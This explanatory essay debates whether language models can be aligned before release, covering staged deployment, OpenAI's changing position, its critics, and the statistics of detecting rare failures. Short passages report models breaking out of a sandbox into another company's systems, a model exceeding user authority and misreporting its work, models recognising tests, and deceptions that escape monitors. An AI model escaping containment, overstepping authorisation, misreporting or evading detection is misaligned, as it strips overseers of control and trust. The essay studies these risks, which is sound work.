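# Whether language models can be aligned in the laboratory or only through use in the world

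## The claim, its different versions and who defends them

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, train these models on huge collections of text and then train them further to serve as assistants. Newer models also operate software and work through long tasks. Alignment is the effort to make a model behave as its developers, its users and the people it affects have good reason to want. The CBS News article *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* defines alignment as whether a system matches humans' intentions and values.

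A model can be capable but badly aligned. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less likely than earlier models to give up on difficult tasks. The company's head of safety systems said the model fell short in staying within what the user had authorised and in how it reported its work to the user.

Some developers argue that nobody can fully align a model before release, because only real use shows how it fails and what people want from it. Their critics answer that tests, simulated attacks and audits can catch many of the same failures at less risk to the public.

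Laboratory evaluation means any test of a model before people use it for real work. The simplest tests are fixed sets of questions with known good answers. More elaborate ones place the model in a simulated office or computer network and record what it does. In red-teaming, people or other models search for inputs that make a model misbehave. Developers can use fixed tests to compare one model with the next on problems they already know about, and red-teaming to look for new ones.

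Developers also shape a model's behaviour before release, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People, usually paid raters working from instructions, compare pairs of responses and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to predict which response a person would prefer. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher with the reward model. Ratings from actual users can be used in the same way, which is one reason people give for thinking that alignment requires deployment.

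### From the sandbox to general release

Deployment means using a model for real purposes, and it comes in degrees. A new model can pass through roughly six stages, though not every model goes through all of them.

- Sandbox. The model runs on computers that the developer has sealed off. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the arrangement the company now uses: sandboxes restrict the model's privileges, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and network barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI sets its own strongest models to break out, as a test of the walls. Most laboratory evaluation belongs on this rung.
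- Internal use. The developer's employees give the model practical work. The files are real and so are the mistakes, which makes this deployment in the full sense even though no customer has seen the model.
- Trusted testers. A few chosen organisations outside the company get access. OpenAI reportedly began with about 20 for its GPT-5.6 model, according to a panellist in IBM's *GPT-5.6 launches, but OpenAI is taking it slow*. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos from the public altogether and offered it to approved organisations only, as ITPro reports in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*.
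- Small A/B test. The developer sends a small random share of ordinary users to the new model and leaves the rest with the old one. Since chance decides who meets which model, a difference in complaints or in misbehaviour points to the model and not to its users.
- Staged release. Access widens in steps, with pauses between them. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes what the pauses are for, namely watching for malicious actors and doing research on potential harms, and puts the time that substantial research of this kind needs at weeks, months and sometimes years.
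- General release. Anyone may use the model, either on the developer's servers or, if the developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), on their own machines.

The last distinction matters to anyone who wants to learn from release. A developer that hosts a model can monitor its use, change it and switch it off, but can do none of this with published weights. In a comment on open model weights, OpenAI told the NTIA, a United States government agency, that it had disrupted groups using its models in cyber operations, and that it could not have done so if the groups had been running the models on their own hardware. Weights can also leak before a developer chooses to publish them. Stability AI meant to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages and began with hosted access, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

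Iterative deployment means releasing models in steps and using what each step reveals to correct the model and prepare the next one. It is a broader idea than staged release, which means releasing one model, or one family of models, in stages with pauses between them. A company could practise iterative deployment without staged release by releasing each new model to everyone at once and fixing its problems in the next model.

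### Four claims under one sentence

The claim that a language model cannot be aligned in the laboratory has at least four versions, and a person can accept one and reject the rest. It can mean that deployment is needed to discover unforeseen failures, to measure how often failures occur, to learn what people want, or to supply feedback for training.

OpenAI made the discovery claim in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), writing that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" because research and testing cannot predict all the ways people will use its technology well or abuse it. Critics and supporters of the claim have quoted that sentence ever since. Chris Hay, an engineer at IBM, goes further and says it is best to put everything "out in the wild", let everybody discover the true problems and then fix them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues from history. He could think of no other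 branch of engineering in which people made the end product safe mostly by thinking about how to make it safe. Aeroplanes crash less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in Linux are harder to find, mostly because people used these things, noticed failures and corrected them.

This argument is persuasive about people, who are inventive, but it is less clearly an argument about alignment. OpenAI's 2023 sentence appears in a passage on use and misuse. When the company later sorted AI failures into categories, in *How we think about safety and alignment*, it separated human misuse from misaligned AI, which it defined as behaviour out of line with relevant human values, instructions, goals or intent. A developer can hardly learn about a new method of fraud from its own staff, but a model that exceeds its authority while tidying a folder may well do so first on an employee's computer.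 Discovering such failures depends on the variety of situations the model meets, and how much of that variety the stages before wide release provide is still an open empirical question.

The measurement claim concerns failures that the developer already knows. A red team can show that a model will give dangerous advice under some conditions, but the harm in practice depends on how common those conditions are. If *pᵢ* is the share of conversations of kind *i*, and *fᵢ* is the share of those conversations in which the model misbehaves, then the misbehaviour rate in use is

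*r = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + p₃f₃ + …*

Laboratory researchers can estimate the *f* terms for the kinds of conversation they have thought of, but they can't find the *p* terms from laboratory work alone. Suppose a model gives bad advice in 30% of conversations in which the user hides a personal crisis, and never otherwise. If one conversation in 10,000 is of this kind, the overall rate of bad advice is 3 in 100,000. If one in 100 is, the rate is 3 in 1,000, a hundred times higher, although the laboratory result is the same.

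So measurement does require real use at some point, but the new model need not go to everyone. An A/B test on a small random share of users estimates the same *r* as a general release, with a larger margin of error. It works poorly only for very rare failures and harms that build up slowly. The *p* terms can even come from an older model's users. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes one such method, deployment simulation, in which an unreleased model writes the next response in real, anonymised conversations that people had with its predecessor, so the method still depends on an earlier deployment.

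The claim about what people want concerns the standard a model should be aligned to. A laboratory can check whether a model follows the developer's rules, but not whether users, and the people around them, would endorse those rules after living with the results. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from early 2023, OpenAI argued that gradual deployment would let people collectively work out what they want "while the stakes are relatively low". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.) Of the four claims, this is the strongest objection to calling a model "fully aligned" before release, because if people form their wishes partly by using the model, no earlier test can contain the complete standard. However, there are other ways to ask people what they want. OpenAI has funded experiments in democratic input and invites public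 comment on its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. The claim is therefore strongest for wishes that people cannot state in advance, and weak for those that a good survey would reveal.

The training claim is that users supply data for improving the model. OpenAI wrote in April 2023 that ChatGPT improves through further training on the conversations people have with it, and that responses users flagged as incorrect had been a main source of data in making GPT-4 more factual. The company reported that GPT-4 was 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual content. This account shows that a developer trains on user feedback, but the 40% figure compares two whole models, so it doesn't show how much the user flags contributed or whether paid raters would have done as well. Training on user feedback also has a weakness, because users reward what pleases them, which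 may not be true or good for them.

### Two claims that often travel with them

The same speeches and documents contain two further arguments, and both can be right even if researchers can detect every alignment failure in a laboratory.

One argument for gradual release is that society needs time to adapt. OpenAI made this argument in 2023 alongside the discovery claim, saying that people must have time to adjust to increasingly capable AI and that everyone affected should have a say in how it develops. On this view, gradual release gives governments time to regulate and workers time to change what they do. It may change the people around the model without changing how safe the model is.

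The other is that safety research needs capable models. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, since these follow instructions better and are easier to steer. If that is true, it is a reason to build such models and give safety researchers access to them, but not to release them, because researchers can study a model in a sandbox or through supervised internal use. Release matters to the research because customers pay for the computers it runs on. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that the case for iterative deployment is primarily a business one, at OpenAI as everywhere else, and that it is essentially a coincidence that safety considerations currently support it too.

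At least one company has tried to separate building AI from selling it. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, has raised $3 billion and concentrates on research. Sutskever told Patel that this money goes further than it appears to, because competitors spend much of their larger budgets on serving customers and on product features. Patel cited public estimates that a company like OpenAI spends $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. It is therefore disputed whether a company can keep pace by doing research without releasing products.

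### OpenAI's position from 2019 to 2026

The case both sides return to is OpenAI's release of GPT-2. In February 2019 the company announced a model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write a page or so of coherent text. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it said it would not release the trained model because it feared people would use it to generate deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. It published a much smaller version, called the decision an experiment, admitted it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months.

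In May 2019 OpenAI added the term "staged release" to the same page and defined it as the gradual release of a family of models over time. The purpose was to let people assess the models, discuss their implications and evaluate the effects after each stage. At each stage the public received a larger version, while partners in AI and security research worked with the largest ones. A version with 774 million parameters was out by August. In its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, OpenAI wrote that it planned to release the full model within months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the public version could change the plan. It released the full model in November.

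Most of the findings in *GPT-2 1.5B release* came from laboratory work done during those nine months by people with special access to the model. Researchers at Cornell University surveyed people on how credible they found the model's texts. The largest version scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72, a difference small enough to make OpenAI more inclined to release the largest. A centre for the study of terrorism at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on four extremist ideologies and showed that it could then produce propaganda for them. OpenAI itself built a detector that recognised about 95% of the model's output, which it judged too low for use on its own. Observation of the public contributed only one finding, that OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. The company added that it could not be aware of all threats, which was unavoidable because people were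 running the published weights on their own machines.

The GPT-2 release therefore supports pausing between stages and giving outsiders access during the pause. It is weak evidence that wide public use reveals what tests miss. OpenAI also could not stop other groups from replicating the model, which limited what the pause could achieve. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had done so.

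*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long survey of large general-purpose models, drew a similar lesson about who should get early access. It warned that staged release may not reveal every possible use, and recommended independent audits during the release and a neutral board to choose the early users. A developer that picks its own testers may pick too narrow a group, and an auditor who depends on the developer for access has a reason to keep unflattering results quiet.

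By early 2023 ChatGPT was public and OpenAI's emphasis had moved. *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that what seems right in theory often turns out strangely in practice, so a developer should deploy less powerful versions first to minimise situations in which it has "one shot to get it right". Even then, OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefit and harm shifted, for instance because deployment helped malicious actors or accelerated an unsafe race. Its statement about the limits of the lab followed on 5 April, and also mentioned that OpenAI had worked for more than six months on making GPT-4 safer and more aligned before releasing it. The company was claiming that laboratory work is insufficient, which is a weaker claim than that it is useless.

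The boldest version of the claim comes from OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025. OpenAI wrote that it had once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden leap, in which case developers can only practise for that moment by treating current systems with outsized caution, as it did with GPT-2. It now expected a series of gradually more useful systems. If progress is continuous in this way, it argued, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because the developer learns from each system how to make the next one safe. But OpenAI also warned against assuming that lessons from earlier models will necessarily hold for later ones, and it expected some models to be too risky to release in the ordinary way. It might keep these in secure settings, limit them to trusted users, or release the tools and discoveries they produce instead of the models themselves.

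Part of that has since happened. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes three stages (research in a sandbox, internal deployment and external deployment) and requires a safety review before a model advances from one to the next. OpenAI has paused internal training at times and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. It now asks for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and accepts that this slows its releases. OpenAI once based its argument on the limits of the laboratory, but every release now depends on what it finds in the sandbox and during internal deployment.

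### Sutskever's change of mind

Safe Superintelligence began with the opposite plan. It meant to take a "straight shot" to superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, without selling weaker products along the way. Its co-founder Ilya Sutskever had been OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024 and had co-signed the GPT-2 announcement.

In an interview that *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) dates to 25 November 2025, Patel asked Sutskever whether this was still the plan. "Maybe," Sutskever answered. He still saw merit in staying out of the market, where competition forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But he also said that the work might take a long time, and that there is value in having powerful AI out in the world where people can see it. Later he said that he now placed more importance on AI "being deployed incrementally and in advance", and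 that this change of mind might affect his company's plans.

Sutskever changed his mind because he thinks that people, including most who work on AI, cannot imagine systems much more powerful than the present ones, and that they need to see such a system rather than read an essay about it. Once they see it, he predicts, rival companies will cooperate on safety, governments and the public will want to act, and developers will become much more paranoid. This is the argument that society needs time to adapt, extended to the developers themselves. It differs from the view that only release reveals failures. Patel, not Sutskever, made the comparison with aeroplanes and Linux, which does concern failures. Sutskever replied that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release, so the only open question was what to release first.

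He did offer one argument that bears on alignment. He pictures a superintelligence as resembling a very gifted 15-year-old who knows little and is eager to learn a profession. It would learn much of what it eventually knows at work, through trial and error. If he is right, the model that leaves the laboratory is unfinished by design, and a test before release measures a system that will be very different after a year on the job. This is the training claim in its most demanding form. It also supports the other side, because a system that keeps changing after its tests needs to be tested repeatedly, and someone must decide what happens when it fails.

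### The critics

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to the company's 2025 account of GPT-2. He considered the release an exemplary case of iterative deployment. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, that many security experts thanked it for the caution, and that none of this depended on expecting AGI to arrive in a leap.

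Brundage was involved himself and is credited on both the announcement and the May update. Documents from the time mostly support his account. In 2019 OpenAI justified its caution by citing the risk of misuse, the likelihood that others would copy the model and the need for publication norms. It did not mention sudden leaps. His account of the method is accurate only from May onwards. In February the company withheld the model and promised only to revisit the strategy, and MIT Technology Review described the later move to staged release as a revision of OpenAI's earlier stance.

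Brundage's larger worry was the burden of proof. If a company remembers its past caution as a mistake, the next person who urges caution has to produce overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, or the company will keep shipping. He called this "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems". The difficulty is real, because the discovery claim can encourage this mentality. Someone who believes that the important failures appear only in use will never have strong evidence of them before release, and so will never delay a release if they require such evidence first.

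Nolan collected other objections. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases very often and changes little each time, and he doubted that OpenAI's systems would differ so little. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, said that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful behaviour before anyone has fully mitigated it, and spoke of "reckless experimenting on the public". The psychologist Gary Marcus saw the whole account as an excuse for releasing a product without first sandboxing it properly and making sure that it is all right.

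Mowshowitz grants more to OpenAI than any of them. He agrees that making models available, with proper precautions and at present levels of capability, does more good than harm, provided the developer also uses the process to find out when to stop. He sees the GPT-2 release this way. Critics had demanded the full model at once, but nobody knew what it would do, and a staged release let OpenAI test whether it was harmless while it could still change course. (Strictly, OpenAI could not recall the versions it had published, only withhold the next one.) The fears look silly only in hindsight. He adds that deploying a model is an odd way to embrace uncertainty when the developer is very unsure whether the deployment is safe and could not undo it.

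Two of his distinctions are useful beyond the quarrel with OpenAI. He separates open from closed iterative deployment and argues that a developer can responsibly be far more aggressive with the closed kind, since it has better options if something goes wrong. He also separates a model's behaviour from the wider effects of releasing it, which he says no study of that behaviour will reveal. ChatGPT set off a rush of spending on language models, brought OpenAI capital and attention, and helped turn it into a product company. Releases also let competitors copy a model's abilities, and they get the industry used to shipping models as soon as they are ready. What a developer learns about alignment from a release has to outweigh these drawbacks as well.

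The philosopher Moti Mizrahi compared AI with medicine in *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, published in The Hill in 2023. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had just told developers that gradual iterative deployment was the best way to address AI's safety challenges. Mizrahi rewrote this statement as a pharmaceutical company's announcement about a drug with known safety problems. He argued that no one would take the announcement seriously, because a drug company must test a drug on volunteers who have given informed consent, then make the case that it is safe and effective, before selling it to the public. He wanted AI companies to bear the same burden of proof.

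Mizrahi goes too far when he calls iterative deployment empty as a safety measure. OpenAI had explained in April of that year that it hosts its models, watches for misuse and builds safeguards against what it sees. His comparison with drug trials is harder to dismiss, and more interesting than a plain demand for laboratory testing. As he notes, approval is followed by a fourth phase, in which researchers study the treatment in a larger population and over a longer time. Medicine thus accepts that early trials miss things and that wide use reveals some of them, but not that this justifies skipping the early trials or leaving the decision to the manufacturer. The volunteers in a trial are also taking a real drug for a real illness, so what Mizrahi asks for corresponds to the trusted-tester rung of the ladder rather than the sandbox.

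The analogy with drug trials is weakest when it comes to purpose. A drug treats a named condition at a stated dose, and a trial can reproduce both. A general assistant has no fixed list of uses, so its developer would have trouble deciding which volunteers and which tasks would make a fair sample. This is the discovery claim again, and medicine has no ready answer to it. A developer could still ask for consent and accept the burden of proof, whatever the product is for.

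### What each position predicts

The positions are closer than their slogans suggest. OpenAI tests for months before it releases, Mowshowitz supports release under conditions, and Mizrahi wants a trial with real people. According to a recent OpenAI article, which RBC-Ukraine summarises in *OpenAI has found a blind spot in AI safety*, fixed tests, observation of real use and adversarial audits by AI agents give stronger evidence together than any one of them gives alone. Fixed tests cover only known risks, and models may recognise them as tests. An audit can expose a weakness but cannot show how often it matters in practice.

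People still disagree about how much each rung of the ladder adds to the one below it, and their positions on this lead to different predictions. The table shows three of these positions in a pure form, which few people hold without reservations. Hay comes close to the view that wide release is necessary, Mowshowitz's preference for closed deployment points towards limited use, and Marcus asks for assurance from sandbox testing.

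| | Wide release is necessary | Limited use is enough | Laboratory tests can catch most failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could a test have caught the failures that people found after release? | Seldom. Most arose from uses that nobody had thought of testing. | Often not in the laboratory, but a trial with staff or chosen testers would have shown them. | Usually. A suitable test existed or was cheap to build, and the developer skipped it or overruled the result. |
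| Do laboratory results forecast misbehaviour rates in use? | Poorly, even when the tests imitate real use. | Only after correction with data from a small group of users or an earlier model. | Well, provided that the test inputs resemble real ones. |
| Does limited use find what general release would find? | No. New kinds of failure keep appearing as users grow in number and variety. | Yes, except for very rare failures and slow-acting harms. | Yes, and it adds little to what the tests had already found. |

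## Theory: how many tests it takes to find a rare failure

Part of the dispute comes down to arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of conversations in which a model fails in some particular way, and suppose that a laboratory draws its test conversations at random from the same mixture that users will bring. A single test passes without a failure with probability 1 − *p*. If the tests are independent of one another, all *n* of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing the failure at least once is

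*P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

When the probability *p* of a failure on each test is small, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* independent tests is almost exactly 1 − e^(−*np*). This chance depends only on the product *np*, so a failure that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many tests to find with the same probability.

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. In a test of 1 million conversations, the expected number of failures, *np*, is 0.1, and the chance of seeing even one is about 9.5%. In a billion real conversations, the developer should expect 100.

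| Failure rate | Chance of seeing it in 1 million tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance | Expected failures in 1 billion conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | almost certain | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 63% | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 9.5% | 30 million | 100 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1% | 300 million | 10 |

The third column follows from the rule of three. If a laboratory runs *n* tests and sees no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate *p* is the value that satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *np* ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/*n*. After a million tests without a failure, the true rate may still be 3 in a million, which means 3,000 failures in a billion conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used about 100,000 conversations, so they gave 0.003% as the rate at which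 they had a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

A single odd answer among hundreds of thousands looks like noise, so auditors tend to recognise a new kind of failure only when it recurs. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new kind once it had appeared ten times, and they allowed for up to ten such kinds. With about 700,000 conversations, the lowest rate they could claim to detect was 0.00286%, or 1 in 35,000. The rule of three alone would have given about 1 in 233,000.

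The formula also assumes that tests are independent, which software engineers usually justify on the grounds that a program resets between demands. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this justification fails for long tasks in which a model uses tools and carries its memory from step to step, so the steps of one such task cannot be counted as independent tests.

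Trying each prompt once doesn't help much either, because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small models 313 harmful requests, without using tricks to get around their safety training. Llama-3.1-8B's most probable answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests.

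### When the tests differ from real use

Test conversations seldom come from the same mixture as real ones, although we have assumed so far that they do. A laboratory cannot reduce the error from this mismatch by running more tests.

Let *f(x)* be the probability that a fixed model misbehaves on input *x*, let *T(x)* be the share of that input among the tests and *U(x)* its share in use. The tested rate is the sum of *T(x)f(x)* over all inputs, and the real rate is the sum of *U(x)f(x)*. The total variation distance between the two mixtures is the largest difference in share that any set of inputs can show between them, or equivalently

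*TV = ½ Σ |U(x) − T(x)|*

Because *f* lies between 0 and 1, the two rates can differ by at most *TV*. They differ by that much if the model always fails on inputs that are more common in use than in the tests and never fails on any others.

Suppose a model fails in 0.01% of laboratory tests, and 1% of real conversations are of a kind missing from the test set. In the worst case, the model always fails in those conversations, and the real failure rate is about 1%, a hundred times the tested rate. If it fails in only one in 100 of them, they still add 0.01 percentage points, making the real rate about double the tested rate.

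For ordinary test suites, the distance is much larger than 1%. Williams and colleagues had a model guess whether a conversation was a test or real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the conversations in every group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of the real ones. The total variation distance is at least the gap between those two figures, so it exceeds 93%. (Many of the tests were exams and coding problems that weren't designed to resemble everyday chat.) With a distance that large, the bound permits almost any failure rate in real use. The test results may still hold in use, but showing that they do requires a further argument.

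Small mismatches can matter because *f* can change greatly between similar inputs. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. When asked about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, one model had about a one-in-a-million probability of giving a harmful answer. The probability rose to 19% with the most dangerous rewording, which asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread". A test set normally contains only one version of a request, so it can miss the wordings that users choose.

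A laboratory can correct for a mismatch between its tests and real use by reweighting the results. Each result is weighted by *U(x)/T(x)*, the share of that kind of conversation in real use divided by its share in the tests. If a kind of conversation makes up half of the tests but 1% of real use, each failure there counts for a fiftieth. This requires knowing *U*, which comes from records of use, and it can't correct for kinds of conversation that were never tested, because they have no results to weight. With an earlier model's records, deployment simulation typically came within a factor of two to five of the real rates. But people bring new tasks to a more capable model, and Williams and colleagues accept that old conversations may not trigger failures that depend on new abilities.

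The same bound applies to a clean trial with chosen testers. An A/B test removes the mismatch while it runs, but next year's users may behave differently.

### How red-teaming reduces the number of tests

Laboratories don't have to test at random, which is their best answer to the problem of needing so many tests. If red-teamers can find inputs that make a failure a thousand times more likely, a failure that occurs in 1 in 10 million random tests will occur in 1 in 10,000 of theirs. They then need 30,000 tests, instead of 30 million, for a 95% chance of seeing it. This is enough for a developer who only wants to find and fix the failure.

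Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that automated red-teaming steers tests towards failures, so it doesn't measure how probable those failures are.

Stratified sampling lets a laboratory test risky conversations heavily and still estimate how often a failure would occur in real use. The laboratory divides conversations into groups, measures the failure rate in each, and weights that rate by the group's share of real use. Suppose that 1 conversation in 1,000 is of a risky kind and that the failure occurs only there, at a rate of 1 in 10,000. A million tests of that kind should produce about 100 failures. Multiplying the group's failure rate by its share of use gives an overall rate of about 1 in 10 million, with a standard error of about 10% of that rate. A million random tests would probably produce no failures.

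This estimate of the overall rate holds only if the failure occurs nowhere outside the suspected conversations. If the laboratory also runs 30,000 tests on all other conversations and sees no failures, the rule of three implies that the failure rate among them could still be as high as 1 in 10,000, a thousand times the estimated overall rate. Concentrating tests where people suspect a failure reduces the number needed to find it there, but ruling it out everywhere else by testing alone takes as many tests as before.

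Importance sampling applies the same correction to individual results. The tester draws samples from a distribution that produces more failures, then weights each by the ratio of its original probability to its probability under the altered distribution. Angell and colleagues alter the model instead of the questions, shifting its internal activations so that it is more likely to give harmful answers. They then sample answers from the altered model and weight them by this ratio. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to measure a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

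This correction requires no knowledge of users, because it concerns the range of answers to one fixed prompt, and anyone with the model's weights can compute both probabilities. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea by training an altered copy of the model to produce the rare event. On two small models, the method estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. For one family of events rarer than 1 in 10 million, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the computation used to train the copy. The paper also warns that the estimate can look stable and still be badly wrong if the altered model seldom produces some route to the failure that the original takes fairly often. Most runs then miss that route altogether, and the occasional run that hits it receives an enormous weight in the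 estimate.

Researchers have tried similar methods on the inputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a search that gradually concentrates tests on failure-prone questions and then reweights the results, with relative standard errors of about 1% for failure rates between 0.1% and 0.01%. Eshra and colleagues work in stages. They find the worst fraction of responses, generate more prompts whose responses are at least as bad, and take the worst fraction of those. Multiplying the fractions gives the estimated rate, so seven stages that each keep the worst tenth reach 1 in 10 million. With as few as 200 evaluations, they could estimate how often models produced extremely long answers. However, they define their prompts through the geometry of another model's vocabulary, and they warn that the results are reference measures for comparing models and do not estimate how often a failure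 will occur in deployment.

### Forecasting from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, asked in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* whether tests that produce no failures could predict failures at a larger scale. They start from the idea that a request the model refused still has some probability of producing an unwanted behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. In a test set of 1,000 refused requests, each has its own probability, and some are higher than others.

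The method converts each probability *q* into a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *q*), which rises with *q*. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar maxima, suggests that under fairly general conditions the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above *ψ* becomes nearly a straight line among the highest scores:

*log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b*

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to the point where *S* equals 1/*N*. About one query in *N* should exceed the score at that point, so they use it to forecast the score of the worst query among *N* in deployment.

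They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, generating 100,000 queries for each. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to forecast the worst case among 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. In another experiment they varied the instructions that set up a model for a particular business, and forecast how likely it was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The forecast probabilities were off by an average of 0.05.

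These are good results for such small samples, but they come from a favourable setting. In most of the misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because sampling full answers took a lot of compute. They never extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, a range that a single extra-large test set could have covered. Most importantly, they drew the test queries and the "deployment" queries from the same source and said they had not studied distribution shift. Angell and colleagues later estimated the probability of harmful answers in general, and forecasts from 30% of their reworded requests fitted the other 70% well. But both parts contained rewordings of the same 309 questions, so this again tested extrapolation to more queries rather than to new kinds of query.

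Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) ran a harder test in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They took prompts written by real people and marked as toxic in the public WildChat collection, and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They attribute such errors partly to tails that curve away from the straight line and partly to rare kinds of input missing from the small sample. A better forecasting method cannot fix the second problem if a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones.

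Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures become predictable from ordinary tests. In two artificial settings, a password game and a grid with traps, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. The idea is attractive because it lets developers build testability into a model. But someone still has to choose the large set of inputs that stands in for deployment during training.

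Testing also has a purely mathematical limit. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) considers tests that try every problem the same number of times, say ten, and are then used to predict what would happen in a thousand tries. Even with unlimited problems, ten tries on each leave a range of answers compatible with the data. Choosing one of them as a forecast requires assuming a particular shape for the tail, so a developer who publishes the forecast should publish the range too.

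### Failures nobody has seen yet

All these methods need a definition of the failure. Supporters of early release worry more about failures that no one has thought to define, but there is a way to estimate even those. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts that I. J. Good published it in 1953, from his work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park.

Take a random sample of *N* conversations and sort whatever failures it contains into kinds. Let *N₁* be the number of kinds that appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next conversation will contain a failure of a kind not yet seen is

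*N₁ / N*

Kinds of failure that appear only once in a sample were nearly missed, so their number indicates how much the sample did miss. If auditors read 100,000 conversations and find 12 kinds of failure once each, the chance that the next conversation contains a new kind is about 12 in 100,000. If they keep reading and every further failure is a repeat, the estimate falls, which gives a developer a rational basis for deciding when to stop the audit.

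The formal guarantee on this estimate is loose. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives one version, in which the error is at most 1/*N* + 2.42√(ln 80/*N*) with 95% confidence. For 100,000 conversations that comes to 1.6 percentage points, more than a hundred times the estimate in the example. The estimate is usually much more accurate than this in practice, but a developer would need over two billion conversations to bring the guaranteed error down to 0.01 percentage points. Auditors can also raise or lower *N₁* by drawing finer or coarser distinctions between kinds.

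More important for this dispute, the estimate holds only for the distribution that supplied the sample. If red-teamers stop finding new kinds of failure, that is evidence of what the same red-teamers would find tomorrow, but little evidence of what 100 million strangers would find. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the method to deployment by also counting situations that appear in the sample too rarely to give a trustworthy result. This refinement is useful, but it still requires a sample of the situations that will occur. Records from deployment meet this requirement better than any laboratory set, until the users or their tasks change.

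### Failures the detector misses

A person or, more often, another model has to recognise each failure. If this detector catches a share *s* of failures, the chance of at least one detection falls to 1 − (1 − *sp*)ⁿ, and the upper bound after a clean run rises to 3/(*sn*). With a detector that catches one failure in ten, a million tests provide as much evidence as 100,000 tests with a perfect detector.

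The same detector would miss the same share of failures in deployment. It would flag about ten of the 100 failures expected in a billion conversations, and on average nine people would have met the failure before the developer noticed it. If *s* is zero for some kind of failure, such as a deception that leaves no trace in the transcript, that detector will never catch it, however much the model is used. Release then helps only if it adds another way to notice the failure, such as a complaint or a visible accident. Angell and colleagues say that a sufficiently strong misaligned system could produce harm that escapes their automated judge, and OpenAI's graders rely partly on the model's written reasoning being honest.

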